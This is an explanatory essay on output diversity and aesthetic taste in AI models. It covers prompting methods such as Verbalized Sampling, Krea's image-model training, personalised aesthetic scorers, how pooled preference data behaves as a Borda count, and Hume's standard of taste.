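A language model that gives the same answer every time may still be able to produce others. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, prompts the model for several answers and the probability of each. A model that has collapsed onto the most typical response will answer "tell me a joke about coffee" with one particular joke. When the prompt requests five jokes and their probabilities, the most typical response is a list, which can reflect the range of jokes the base model learned.

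In creative-writing tests, the method raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. After preference training, Tulu 3's poems had about two thirds of the base model's variety with the method and 24 percent with an ordinary prompt. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters' scores rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for pairs of poems and from 1.83 to 3.01 for pairs of jokes.

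The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may contribute less than the list. A request for several jokes without probabilities scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or slightly worse, though it tested questions with many valid answers, not fiction. In Zhang and colleagues' poem ratings, a plain list scored only 2.07, so the probabilities may help more with some kinds of writing than others.

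Rewording a prompt can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most language models would say and do something else. Among the metaphors that the labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompts mostly spread the answers more evenly over ideas the models already used.

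Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared ways to vary names across a collection of stories. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help, but the table shows three methods that did. The second column gives the chance that two randomly drawn characters share a name (calculated from the published components for the middle two rows). The later columns give the share of characters whose names appear in official name registers.

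| Method | Shared names | Real names, English | Real names, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 52% | 43% |
| Ban the model's 20 commonest names | 1.6% | 20% | 9% |
| Second model reviews names against a database | 1.0% | 38% | 21% |
| Speculative naming | 0.4% | 44% | 42% |

In speculative naming, the model writes a story with placeholders for names and proposes five sets of names, each with a probability. A program then picks the most probable set that contains no overused names. These include names the model habitually overuses and names already used in the current run. The method takes 3.3 times as many tokens as writing an ordinary story.

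Ban lists seem to both reduce repetition and displace it, though Mozo Quesada and colleagues say they only displace it. In their figures, the ban cut the chance of a shared name by more than three quarters, but names that had not been favourites before became more common. Google's Gemma used the name Hemlock more often, and many models began inventing names. A program that keeps counting names can catch the new favourites too.

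Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that keep good but rare answers when selecting preference data, or that reward novelty and surprise along with usefulness. These methods could make varied answers the default, so users wouldn't need a special prompt. But training can also replace one repetition with another. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma fine-tuned to avoid overused phrases, it used the targeted names less but started repeating others.

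Readers may not notice the improvement in a single story. Three annotators, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the names from speculative naming more natural than the ordinary ones in six of the eight comparisons with a clear majority, which could easily be chance. They leaned towards the ordinary stories on creativity, but that difference wasn't significant either. Someone who reads two stories can't tell that Elara appears in thousands of others. Neither can raters who supply preference data one pair at a time, so they can't penalise a name for being overused.

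## Krea's image models and training on one chosen taste

Most of the remedies so far keep an averaged score and try to limit its effects. Krea, a San Francisco company that sells AI tools for making images and video, argued in 2025 that developers should stop averaging tastes. It had just trained an image generator, FLUX.1 Krea, to produce a look its own team liked. Krea and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, built it together and released it on 31 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. Krea's next generator, Krea 2, came out in 2026 and still uses an aesthetic score in training.

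### The argument against averaged taste

Krea wanted to get rid of the "AI look" of shiny skin, blurred backgrounds and oversaturated colour, which it blamed partly on aesthetic scoring models. According to *FLUX 1 Krea*, a copy of the company's write-up, the LAION predictor is heavily biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. The caption counts by Taylor and colleagues are consistent with the bias towards women.

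The write-up also points out that many scorers are versions of CLIP that shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 loses about 95 percent of its pixels, along with most skin pores and film grain, so the scorer can hardly tell natural skin from waxy skin. A scorer that took larger pictures would reduce this problem, whatever taste it had learned.

Krea also thinks that mixing different people's tastes in the training data does harm when the goal is beauty, though it accepts that large and varied data help with goals that have a right answer, such as legible lettering and correct anatomy. In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. A developer could train a good model for either user from that person's choices, but a model trained on both sets would satisfy neither. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation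 model* (2025), a reader's notes on Krea's post, lists the symptoms of mixing as simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a much narrower range of colour treatments.

Krea kept pretraining broad and then deliberately biased the generator. It regards mode collapse as useful in this last stage because the collapse steers the generator towards the outputs the developer has chosen. The method needs a "raw" base model, one that earlier fine-tuning hasn't given a polished look. Krea found that fewer than a million very good samples were enough for large gains, and that their quality mattered more than their number. The chosen look was mainly photographic, and the model's documentation, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea dev*, describes a focus on aesthetic photography.

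### Two groups and one saturation setting

Suppose half of a generator's users like a colour saturation of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other half like 8. If a developer trains the generator to produce the average, 5, the result is three points from every user's ideal. Choosing 2 or 8 instead would suit one group perfectly and miss the other group's ideal by six points.

Which is better depends on how fast liking falls with distance. In every row of the table, users rate a picture at their ideal 10 and a picture six points away 1, so picking one group's ideal always gives an average rating of 5.5. (The first three rows use the formula 10 − 9 × (distance/6)^k, with k equal to 2, 1 and ½.)

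| How liking falls | Rating one point from the ideal | Both groups' rating of the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly at first, then faster | 9.75 | 7.75 |
| Steadily | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Fast at first, then more slowly | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Not at all for two points, then straight to 1 | 10 | 1 |

In the first row, the compromise is the best setting overall because the mean minimises the average squared distance. When liking falls steadily, every setting from 2 to 8 gives the same average. When liking falls fast at first, 5 is the worst setting between the two ideals. In the last row, the compromise gives both groups the lowest rating in the example, and a developer would do much better by tossing a coin to pick one group.

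Saturation may be closer to the first row, since most people tolerate slightly dull colours. Whole styles are probably closer to the last row, because it is hard to imagine admirers of either fashion photographs or minimalist drawings wanting a picture halfway between the two.

Even where the compromise has the highest average score, nobody gets a 10. Two generators with saturation set to 2 and 8 would give everyone a 10, and so would one generator with a saturation control. A narrow taste is therefore a serious problem for users only if they can't switch to another generator.

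The example doesn't quite match how preference training works, because a preference model learns from choices between pictures rather than by averaging people's ideals. If users compare pictures with saturations of 2, 5 and 8, they split evenly on every pair, even 2 against 5, because those who want 8 prefer 5 to 2. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three pictures the same score, and training a generator on those scores doesn't push it towards 5. The scores then depend on features that both groups mildly agree on, perhaps a tidy composition or a clean background. This may explain the blandness Krea describes better than a literal midpoint does.

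A direct test would train three versions of one base model, one on each group's choices and one on the merged data. Each group would then rate pictures from all three. If the merged version came second with both groups, it might still be the best single model to offer. Krea's claim that the merged version satisfies no one would hold only if both groups rated it about as low as the version trained for the other group.

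### How Krea 2 selects its training images

Krea 2 is the first image generator the company trained from scratch. In its launch post, Krea (2026) complained that other models default to images that are "polished, safe, and nice". In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues object to choosing training images by aesthetic score, since a filter may discard images that the photographer blurred on purpose. They do use quality and aesthetic scores as training moves to higher resolutions, but only to drop extremely poor images. Unlike Baidu, they don't show the model high-scoring images more often.

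They also argue that an undesirable image can be worth keeping if its caption describes it accurately. A generator trained on many pictures captioned as blurred learns what blur looks like, so its developers can later steer it away from blur, and presumably users can ask for blur when they want it.

The team kept AI-generated images out of pretraining. They found that even a small share biased the model's output, because these images are easier to learn than real ones. Excluding them also removes one way a new model could pick up the look of older generators, though the classifiers that detect them probably miss some. The exclusion applies only to pretraining. Krea's model card lists synthetic data among the training data, and the technical report describes synthetic preference pairs at a later stage.

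Selection became stricter as training went on. In a middle stage, the team picked sources for their quality and range of styles. It then fine-tuned the model on a small, hand-picked set of "highly aesthetic images", with the stated aim of biasing it towards attractive results. The team trained separate versions for different visual domains and merged them into one. Merging helped less in the later stages because the improvements in different versions began to conflict. This partly supports Krea's view that specialised models combine badly, although a domain such as portraiture isn't a taste.

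### The rewards that remain

After fine-tuning, the team trains Krea 2 on preferences with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the generator directly on pairs of pictures, without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred picture relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. Because the objective depends only on this ratio, training can succeed even as both pictures become less likely. If the preferred picture becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the ratio rises fivefold. The lost probability goes to other pictures, which may be worse than either. The team found that this drift produced fine-grained visual artefacts, and modified DPO to reduce the drift.

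The first round uses synthetic pairs. The second uses only human choices, which Krea collects in house from people who know the model's strengths and quirks. The technical report doesn't state how many people took part, how Krea chose them or how often they disagreed.

Reinforcement learning comes last, with four rewards:

- a general aesthetic score
- a score for following the prompt
- a score for rendering text
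- a score for avoiding structural errors, such as extra fingers

The aesthetic score comes from an open-source vision-language model that the team fine-tuned on the preference data from the previous stage, so Krea 2 still trains on a single number for beauty. Krea uses its own annotators instead of other people's, but if they like different things, the score blends their tastes as any preference model would. Colleagues at one company may well have more similar tastes than the public, though.

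Lee and colleagues call aesthetic rewards inherently subjective, but they score prompt-following by breaking each prompt into requirements that a judge model can check one by one. A blur the user asked for could then count as a requirement. The technical report doesn't give the rewards' weights, so a high score for beauty may still outweigh a missed requirement.

The same pressure towards one look appeared in the language model that Krea trained to expand prompts. Users tend to type short prompts, but the image generator learned from long captions. When the team rewarded the expander for the quality of the resulting pictures, it could settle on a single safe style, so they added a reward for visual differences between pictures made from the same prompt. Variety quickly collapsed when they tried phasing out that reward during training, so they kept it throughout. The report describes this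 reward only for the expander, not for the generator.

The team also gave the expander extra examples of visually rich, artistic images and a slight bias towards photographic descriptions, so someone who types only "a fox" will still get a picture shaped by Krea's choices.

### Style controls and Krea 3

Krea 2 gives users more control than a text prompt does by letting them supply one or more pictures as style references, weight each one, and mix them. In the saturation example, someone who wants 8 could supply a picture with a saturation of 8. The main difficulty was separating style from content, because the subject of a reference picture tends to appear in the generated image.

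Krea also released a "Raw" version of the model from before the final training stages, so that others can fine-tune it. The emphasis has changed since FLUX.1 Krea, which offered one taste in 2025, as Krea 2 has a default house taste but gives users several ways to depart from it. Cloudflare's catalogue page, *Krea 2 Large*, describes the larger version as having "softer post-training" and rawer, more flexible output, including motion blur and grain. That fits the idea that heavy training on preferences narrows a model's output, but size could also explain the difference, since the larger version is more than twice the size of the medium one.

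Krea 3, released in October 2026, is an editing model. The announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes* (2026), promotes its speed, its price of six cents an image and its ability to edit part of a picture without changing the rest. It mentions "Krea 2's eye for style" only in passing. Much of what Krea 3 promises is easier to check than a claim about taste, because there is a right answer to whether, for example, a product's label survives an edit.

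### The evidence and the choice of tastes

Most of the evidence that these models please people comes from the companies that make them. Black Forest Labs' announcement, *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, claims that the model matched the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference assessments, but gives no figures. Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 ranks in the top ten on the text-to-image leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and second among independent labs.

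Both measures pool the choices of many people, so they are odd measures of success for a company that rejects averaged preferences. If a generator trained on one team's taste does well with the public, earlier scoring models may simply have predicted poorly what most people like, in which case a better average would have helped too.

Independent evidence is limited. FLUX.1 Krea followed unconventional prompts better than the other Flux models that Guo and colleagues tested. But with ordinary prompts, its pictures got almost the same average HPSv3 score as Flux Dev's. By that measure, its default look was about as conventional, although HPSv3 may not capture the difference in texture that Krea cared about. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training on a narrow taste, because Krea started from a rawer base model than the released Flux Dev.

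The better argument for Krea's approach is that the company openly presents its model's look as its own preference. Schuhmann also chose the look he preferred, but other developers then used his predictor as a general measure of quality, and it shaped generators whose users had never heard of it. Krea's users can know that they are getting one company's taste, and they can compare it with others because Krea's site also offers models from Google, ByteDance and Black Forest Labs. If fewer than a million good samples are enough, many small studios could afford to train an open base model to match their own taste.

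Krea is less open about what its taste consists of. Users can see the pictures, but not who judged them or what instructions the judges had. Competition also helps only if developers choose different tastes, and companies that sell to the same advertisers may not. A style that few people would pay for might never get a model. In *A New Krea*, the founders Perez and Rodriguez set out the more ambitious aim of building models that learn each user's taste, which would require personal scorers.

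A company can also stop offering a model whose taste people like. According to the *flux 3* page, FLUX.1 Krea no longer runs on Krea's own service. Its weights are still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so people who liked its pictures can run it themselves, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

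## Scorers that keep disagreement between raters

Krea replaced an average taste with its own team's. Other researchers keep the disagreement between raters in the data and train scorers to predict either the spread of a crowd's ratings or the rating a particular person would give.

### Vote counts in AVA and the NIMA scorer

Early work on these scorers dates from the 2010s, and researchers now use it mainly as a source of data and a baseline. In *AVA*, Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) collected photographs from 1,447 DPChallenge contests and kept the number of votes at each score for every photograph, with an average of 210 votes per photograph. The LAION predictor later learned only from the averages. A single bell curve described most photographs' votes well, and a mixture of three curves fitted only slightly better. It was therefore probably rare for half the voters to love a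 photograph and half to hate it, as with the earlier image that received five 1s and five 10s.

The width of the curve still varied, and photographs with wide curves tended to be unconventional. One entry to a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a high variance of 5.27. Its comments suggest that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude.

Murray and colleagues based this conclusion on examples, so it is suggestive at best. The contest rules also affected how much voters disagreed. Eleven of the 20 contests with the least disagreement were "free studies", which let photographers submit anything. In a themed contest, voters can disagree about whether an entry fits the theme as well as about taste.

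Five years later, Talebi and Milanfar trained a network to predict the whole distribution of scores. For each photograph, *NIMA* (2017) outputs ten probabilities, one for each score from 1 to 10. The usual loss for such outputs, cross-entropy, ignores the order of the scores. Suppose every voter gives a photograph a 7. One network predicts half 7s and half 8s, and another predicts half 7s and half 1s. Cross-entropy is 0.69 for both, though the first prediction is much closer to the actual votes.

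NIMA's loss is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

loss = √[(1/10) × sum over k of (P(k) − Q(k))²]

Here P(k) is the share of voters who gave a score of k or lower, and Q(k) is the network's prediction of that share. The loss is 0.16 for the first network and 0.39 for the second. The loss also distinguishes the two images that both averaged 5.5. If a network predicts five 5s and five 6s for the image that got five 1s and five 10s, its squared error on the average is zero, but its earth mover's distance is 0.45.

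A loss of this kind can help even when the data records no disagreement between raters. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2016) applied one to photographs that each had a single score, and the trained model predicted those scores better than ordinary regression did.

The main drawback of learning a distribution is that it takes many ratings per image. If half of all raters would like an image, a sample of 210 raters estimates that share with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and a sample of 25 raters with a standard error of 10 points. A developer who can collect a million ratings could cover fewer than 5,000 images at AVA's rate of about 210 ratings per image, or a million images with one rating each.

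Developers can also discard the distribution after a model has predicted it. *Learned Perceptual Image Enhancement* (2017) reduces NIMA's predicted distribution to an average by multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results.

### Predicting one person's ratings

A predicted distribution can show that half of all raters will love a picture, but not which raters. A personal scorer tries to predict who will love it by using information about the rater as well as the picture.

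Raters disagree a lot, especially about art. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, estimate that two people's ratings of the same paintings correlate at only 0.19, while the averages of two separate groups of about 23 people correlate at 0.84. The average therefore measures the group's opinion reliably but predicts any one member's ratings poorly. Even a perfect prediction of the average would correlate at only about 0.43 with individual ratings, the square root of 0.19.

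Those paintings come from LAPIS, the first dataset of art built for training personal scorers. Maerten, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 552 people online to rate 11,723 artworks from 0 to 100, with about 24 raters per work. They also recorded each rater's age, gender, nationality, education and interest in art.

Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, trained several scorers on LAPIS. One that learned from average ratings reached a correlation of 0.81 with the averages but only 0.38 with individual ratings, which is close to the ceiling for a scorer that gives every rater the same score. Scorers that learned from individual ratings and received the raters' traits reached 0.67 to 0.71 with individual ratings. They also tested photographs from PARA, a dataset of 31,220 images that Yang et al. (2022), in *Personalized Image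 Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes*, published with information about each rater. The gain there was smaller, from 0.57 to between 0.71 and 0.74.

To find out which information helps, Maerten and colleagues removed one kind at a time and retrained.

| Information removed | Correlation with individual ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Rater's interest in art | 0.55 |
| Rater's age | 0.69 |
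| Artwork's style and genre | 0.56 |
| Measured properties such as colour and symmetry | 0.70 |

The correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.28 when the team tested the scorer on new people as well as new works. The higher figure came from people whose ratings of other works were already in the training data, so it is weaker evidence that interest in art predicts taste than it first appears.

A likely explanation is that the traits partly serve to identify individual raters. The art questionnaire gives 11 values per person, which a network could use to recognise a rater whose ratings it has already learned. Removing age would hardly affect this recognition, but removing the questionnaire would.

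Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad tested whether profiles of new raters could predict how far each rater's scores would lie above or below the crowd's. Predictions that used the full profile were worse than those that ignored it. The best single trait, interest in art, explained 1.8 percent of the variance on LAPIS, which reduces the typical error by less than 1 percent. The rater's own scores for other works explained 19 percent on LAPIS, and 18 and 31 percent on two sets of photographs.

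This test predicts one number per person, so it can't show whether a trait goes with liking particular kinds of picture. Much of what it captures may be how generously people score, and someone who adds ten points to every score doesn't have different taste. Some evidence does link traits to kinds of picture. Maerten and colleagues found that raters with less interest in art scored abstract works consistently lower, a pattern that was less apparent among other raters.

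Chen and colleagues instead compared the distributions of scores from different groups, and found that they differed most by education and least by gender. For art, the groups with the most distinctive scores included people with doctorates and people with only primary education, but these groups supplied just 1.5 and 0.9 percent of the data, so a few unusual individuals could account for much of the difference.

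### How many ratings a personal scorer needs

A user's own ratings are more informative than a profile, and a scorer doesn't need many of them. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) used ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Its model represents each picture with eight numbers and each person with four, and it estimates the person's four from a handful of their judgments. Higashi calculated accuracy separately for each person, so a rater's tendency to give high ratings can't inflate it. With 20 ratings per person, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose by 0.09 for artworks, about three times the gain for faces. *Undertone* (2026) reports significant gains on LAPIS with ten or more ratings, using vision-language models without retraining them.

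Higashi also tested how raters differ. In the simplest version of the model, everyone likes the same features, and people differ only in how much each feature matters to them. This was enough for faces. For artworks, predictions improved when the model also allowed a person to dislike features that most people like. Most LAPIS raters preferred figurative works to abstract ones, but 28 percent leaned toward abstract works. For those raters, an average score gets the direction of the preference wrong, so adjusting only its strength would not correct the error.

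The share was much smaller when a different group rated the same artworks, so the 28 percent depends on who the raters were. A predicted distribution likewise describes the rater pool it came from, and other people may disagree in different ways.

### Guessing taste from age, gender or education

Asking a user for 20 ratings takes some effort, so a developer might prefer to tell a large model the user's age and gender and ask what such a person would like. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that handle both images and text, all since superseded, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models judged the technical quality and appeal of PARA's photographs and the emotion a viewer would feel, and the team compared their answers with those of real raters.

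When given no information about the viewer, 17 of the 19 models gave answers closest to women's on all three tasks. On the appeal task, 17 were also closest to people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to people with a university education. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and a group whose ratings lie near the overall average would match many models for that reason alone.

When the team added the viewer's gender to the prompt, 17 models' predictions of emotion became closest to men's. For 13 of the 15 models with published figures, adding gender made the predictions less like women's real answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also predicted fear more often when the prompt described the viewer as female, younger or less educated. Real groups can differ, so a difference between groups isn't necessarily an error. But a model is probably relying on a stereotype if it predicts women's responses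 less accurately when the prompt includes their gender.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad found the same danger with fuller descriptions. They wrote a short profile of each real rater and had Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from 2024, rate pictures as that person would. In one set of photographs, the harshest real raters were people aged 21 to 25 and amateur photographers. The model instead gave higher ratings the older and more experienced the simulated viewer was, which reversed the real differences. One real rater gave a photograph 1 out of 10, and every simulated viewer gave it an 8.

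The model's written comments were still in character. A simple classifier could use them to identify the level of photographic experience specified in the prompt, with an accuracy score of 0.70 where chance is 0.50. Someone who checked only whether the comments sounded right would have trusted ratings that were wrong. The study covers one small model at settings that remove most randomness, so newer models may do better. Their ratings would still need to be compared with those of real raters.

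### Privacy and narrowed exposure

Profiles are also more intrusive than ratings. PARA's include age, gender, education and personality test scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such traits may not always be available. Rating pictures is less of a burden on users. LAPIS raters took about 30 minutes to rate 250 works, so 20 ratings would take less than two and a half minutes. Higashi found that the four numbers describing a person encoded their preferences but not their self-reported demographics.

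A record of someone's taste is still personal data, and it has commercial value. Maerten and colleagues suggest using personal scorers to tailor advertisements to people's online activity, such as their likes. A developer could reduce the risk by storing the four numbers only on the user's device.

A personal scorer could also narrow what its user sees. Suppose someone rates two abstract paintings low and the scorer stops showing abstract work. The user can't rate any more of it, so the scorer gets no data on whether those two were exceptions or whether the user's taste has changed. This is a concern because, in the LAPIS data, people with more interest in art were less inclined to mark abstract works down. Perhaps they came to like such works through exposure, or perhaps people who already liked them became interested in art. If exposure matters, a scorer that fits a beginner's taste well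 could help keep that taste from changing. Reserving some places for pictures whose scores are uncertain would limit this, but the user would see more pictures they dislike. None of these studies followed users for long enough to measure the effect.

### Pooled choices and the Borda count

Developers who train preference models often pool everyone's choices and ignore who made them. The resulting scores tend to rank items by Borda count, which is an item's average probability of beating the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result assuming unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, a fixed set of items, and a model that can give each item any score.

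Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three pictures, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each picture beats each of the others. A picture's Borda score is the sum of its shares, and ordering the pictures by Borda score gives the same result as ordering them by average rank.

| Picture | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
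| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by a majority, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices ranks B first. It scores B about 0.31 points above A, which implies that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, when in fact 60 percent prefer A. Training a generator on these scores would magnify the error. If A and B were equally common at the start, a β of 0.05 would lead the generator to produce about 450 copies of B for every copy of A.

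*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every rival. Choosing B is still defensible because nobody ranks it last, while 40 percent of raters rank A last. Whether B is the better choice depends partly on how much the two groups care, which their choices don't record.

C's influence is harder to defend. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. If the generator that made the training pictures often produced slightly worse versions of B, those versions would raise B's score further.

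Raters can exploit this too. If the 60 percent who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda scores would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid annotators who never use the finished model have little reason to bother, but an organised group of users might.

The pooled result would move towards the majority's choice if raters compared A with B far more often than either with C. Real preference data also don't come from a fixed list of candidates, because a generator can produce endless outputs and developers often collect new comparisons as it changes. The theorem therefore indicates what pooling tends to do, but it doesn't exactly describe any released scorer.

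Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that scores learned from pooled choices still rank items by their average value to raters if the differences between raters are random and have the same distribution for every item. Divisive pictures break this condition because opinions of them vary more than opinions of bland ones. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from pooled choices alone, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula wouldn't solve the problem.

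### Estimating a spread from choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each item a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, as HPSv3 later did for pictures. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If A's mean is one point above B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, raters choose A 92 percent of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3, they choose it only 63 percent of the time. An item that wins only slightly more than half its comparisons even against much weaker rivals therefore gets a wide curve. Another version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, as NIMA does, so it can also represent two opposed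 camps.

This method needs no extra ratings or information about raters, so it requires less data and protects privacy better than the others. However, it can't predict which users would like a divisive item. It must also infer the spread from patterns across many comparisons, which is harder when each output appears in only one.

The team tested it on choices between chatbot answers. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the data given to the model didn't show which criterion each rater had used. In the bell-curve version, the text of the answers could explain 0.53 of the variation in the mixed data, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness choices alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness choices alone. The drop shows that the method can detect hidden disagreement.

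The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 percent of the time. The version of the new model with several possible scores did so 32 percent of the time when they compared averages, but only 13 percent when they compared the first percentile of each distribution, a pessimistic estimate of how good the answer is. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 percent with either method, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The safety improvement came from judging each answer by its worst plausible score, since predicting the distribution did not make the model safer by itself.

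### Choosing what to produce

For art, the same cautious rule would favour bland images over divisive ones. The table applies several rules to the two images that average 5.5. Image A gets only 5s and 6s, while image B gets only 1s and 10s.

| Rule for choosing | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 5.5 | 5.5 | Tie |
| Highest score from the least pleased tenth of raters | 5 | 1 | A |
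| Highest score from the most pleased tenth | 6 | 10 | B |
| Most raters giving at least 5 | 100% | 50% | A |
| Most raters giving at least 8 | 0% | 50% | B |

Even if a scorer predicted both distributions perfectly, the choice between these rules would still depend on what the picture is for. A generator that shows several pictures at once can include both A and B, which is a simple form of pluralistic alignment.

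Personal scorers avoid the choice of how to combine different people's preferences only when each user gets a separate picture. A film poster or a shared default is the same for everyone, so the developer must still decide how to combine the individual predictions. Even for a single user, someone has to decide whether to aim for what that person likes now or leave room for what they might come to like.

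## Whether taste has a standard, and what a score could measure

Leaving room for a user's taste to change matters most if some tastes are better than others. A scorer that fits people's earlier taste too closely holds them back if learning to like abstract painting helps them notice something worth noticing, but does little harm if they only swap one liking for another. Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these happens when taste changes, and their answers imply different things about what a score measures.

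Suppose an aesthetic predictor gives a grainy photograph 6.5 out of 10. If the predictor is accurate, the score is evidence of the average rating its rater pool would give. People disagree about whether it is evidence of anything more.

### Hume's qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume first sets out the view that taste has no standard. On this view, a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can have different feelings about one object and all be right. Hume agrees that beauty is not a quality in things, but he thinks that some qualities naturally tend to please people, and that some people are better than others at noticing them.

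In his example, from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a barrel. One calls it good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

Hume's standard is the "joint verdict" of judges who have five qualities:

- good sense, which includes seeing how the parts of a work serve its purpose
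- delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients
- practice in the art
- experience of comparing many works
- freedom from prejudice, which includes taking up the viewpoint of the intended audience

Hume considered two sources of disagreement blameless. One is temperament, which changes with age, so a reader's favourite might be Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50. The other is the customs of one's time and country. *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* offers some support for the second. It found that Chinese and western viewers responded differently to traditional Chinese and western paintings, although both groups preferred landscapes to pictures of people.

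On Hume's view, the photograph's score of 6.5 is evidence of quality only if the raters are qualified and mostly agree. If half of the qualified judges would give it a 9 and the other half a 4 because their temperaments differ, there is no joint verdict for the score to estimate. Hume also thought a critic was wrong to "confine his approbation to one species or style of writing". A scorer that marks down every blurred picture has a similar fault.

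Critics of Hume often argue that his standard is circular, because people need to know which works are good before they can tell who judges well. Hume's answer is that whether someone has good sense or delicacy is a question of fact. That works for delicacy, since emptying a barrel of wine can show whether a taster was right to detect iron in it. It works less well for practice and comparison, because judges learn from works that earlier judges admired. Hume himself thought that ranking John Bunyan equal to Joseph Addison was like calling a molehill as high as a mountain, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has kept far more readers than Addison's essays. Hume could say that time corrected his error, but then the standard may be hard to use when people most need it, before time has settled the question.

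### Judgment or conformity

Developers apply something like Hume's standard when they admit only raters who agree with professionals, as HPSv3 did. But a rater can agree with professionals either by seeing the same qualities in an image or by knowing what professionals like.

Suppose an entrance test has 20 pairs of pictures. In ten pairs, one picture has a subtle flaw that a perceptive person would notice. In the other ten, the pictures differ only in style, and the professionals prefer the fashionable one. A perceptive candidate with independent taste scores about 15, getting the first ten right and about half of the rest. A candidate who misses every flaw but knows the fashion also scores about 15, getting about half of the first ten right by chance and all of the rest.

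*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* argues that experts may be especially prone to conformity, because they see famous works more often and know what their peers admire. Its main example is the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren. The Vermeer expert Abraham Bredius mistook van Meegeren's *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* for a Vermeer, called it Vermeer's masterpiece and praised its expression. Yet when van Meegeren had exhibited under his own name, a reviewer had written that his figures of Christ were often "insipid and sweet".

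The comparison is imperfect because the reviewer was writing about different paintings. A wine experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. Tasters described the same wine as complex and balanced when they thought it was a great wine, and as simple and unbalanced when they thought it was a table wine.

The public conforms too. In an online experiment with more than 14,000 participants, some people chose songs without seeing what others had downloaded, while the rest joined one of eight separate groups that showed download counts. Different songs became hits in different groups. Songs that did best among the independent listeners never did very badly in the groups, and those that did worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. This suggests that independent choices can identify very good and very bad songs, but success among the rest depends heavily on chance.

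Developers can remove some of these influences by hiding the maker's name and other people's votes. They could also make entrance tests more like the barrel, for example by moving one shadow in a photograph to see who notices, or by repeating some pairs a month later to check whether raters are consistent. To test for prejudice, they could show the same picture to some candidates as a museum piece and to others as a student's work. Candidates could pass all these tests without sharing the developer's taste.

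### Liking after repeated viewing

Hume also thought that one look was not enough to judge a work, because some "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first and then loses its appeal. If he was right, models trained on quick choices may overrate pictures that people would soon tire of.

But seeing something often can also make people like it more, an effect called mere exposure. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting showed a class Impressionist paintings for about two seconds each over 21 meetings. He showed the less reproduced paintings four times each and the more reproduced ones once. Other students and older adults had preferred the more reproduced paintings, but this class chose them only 48 percent of the time. Cutting concluded that frequent reproduction helps keep famous paintings popular.

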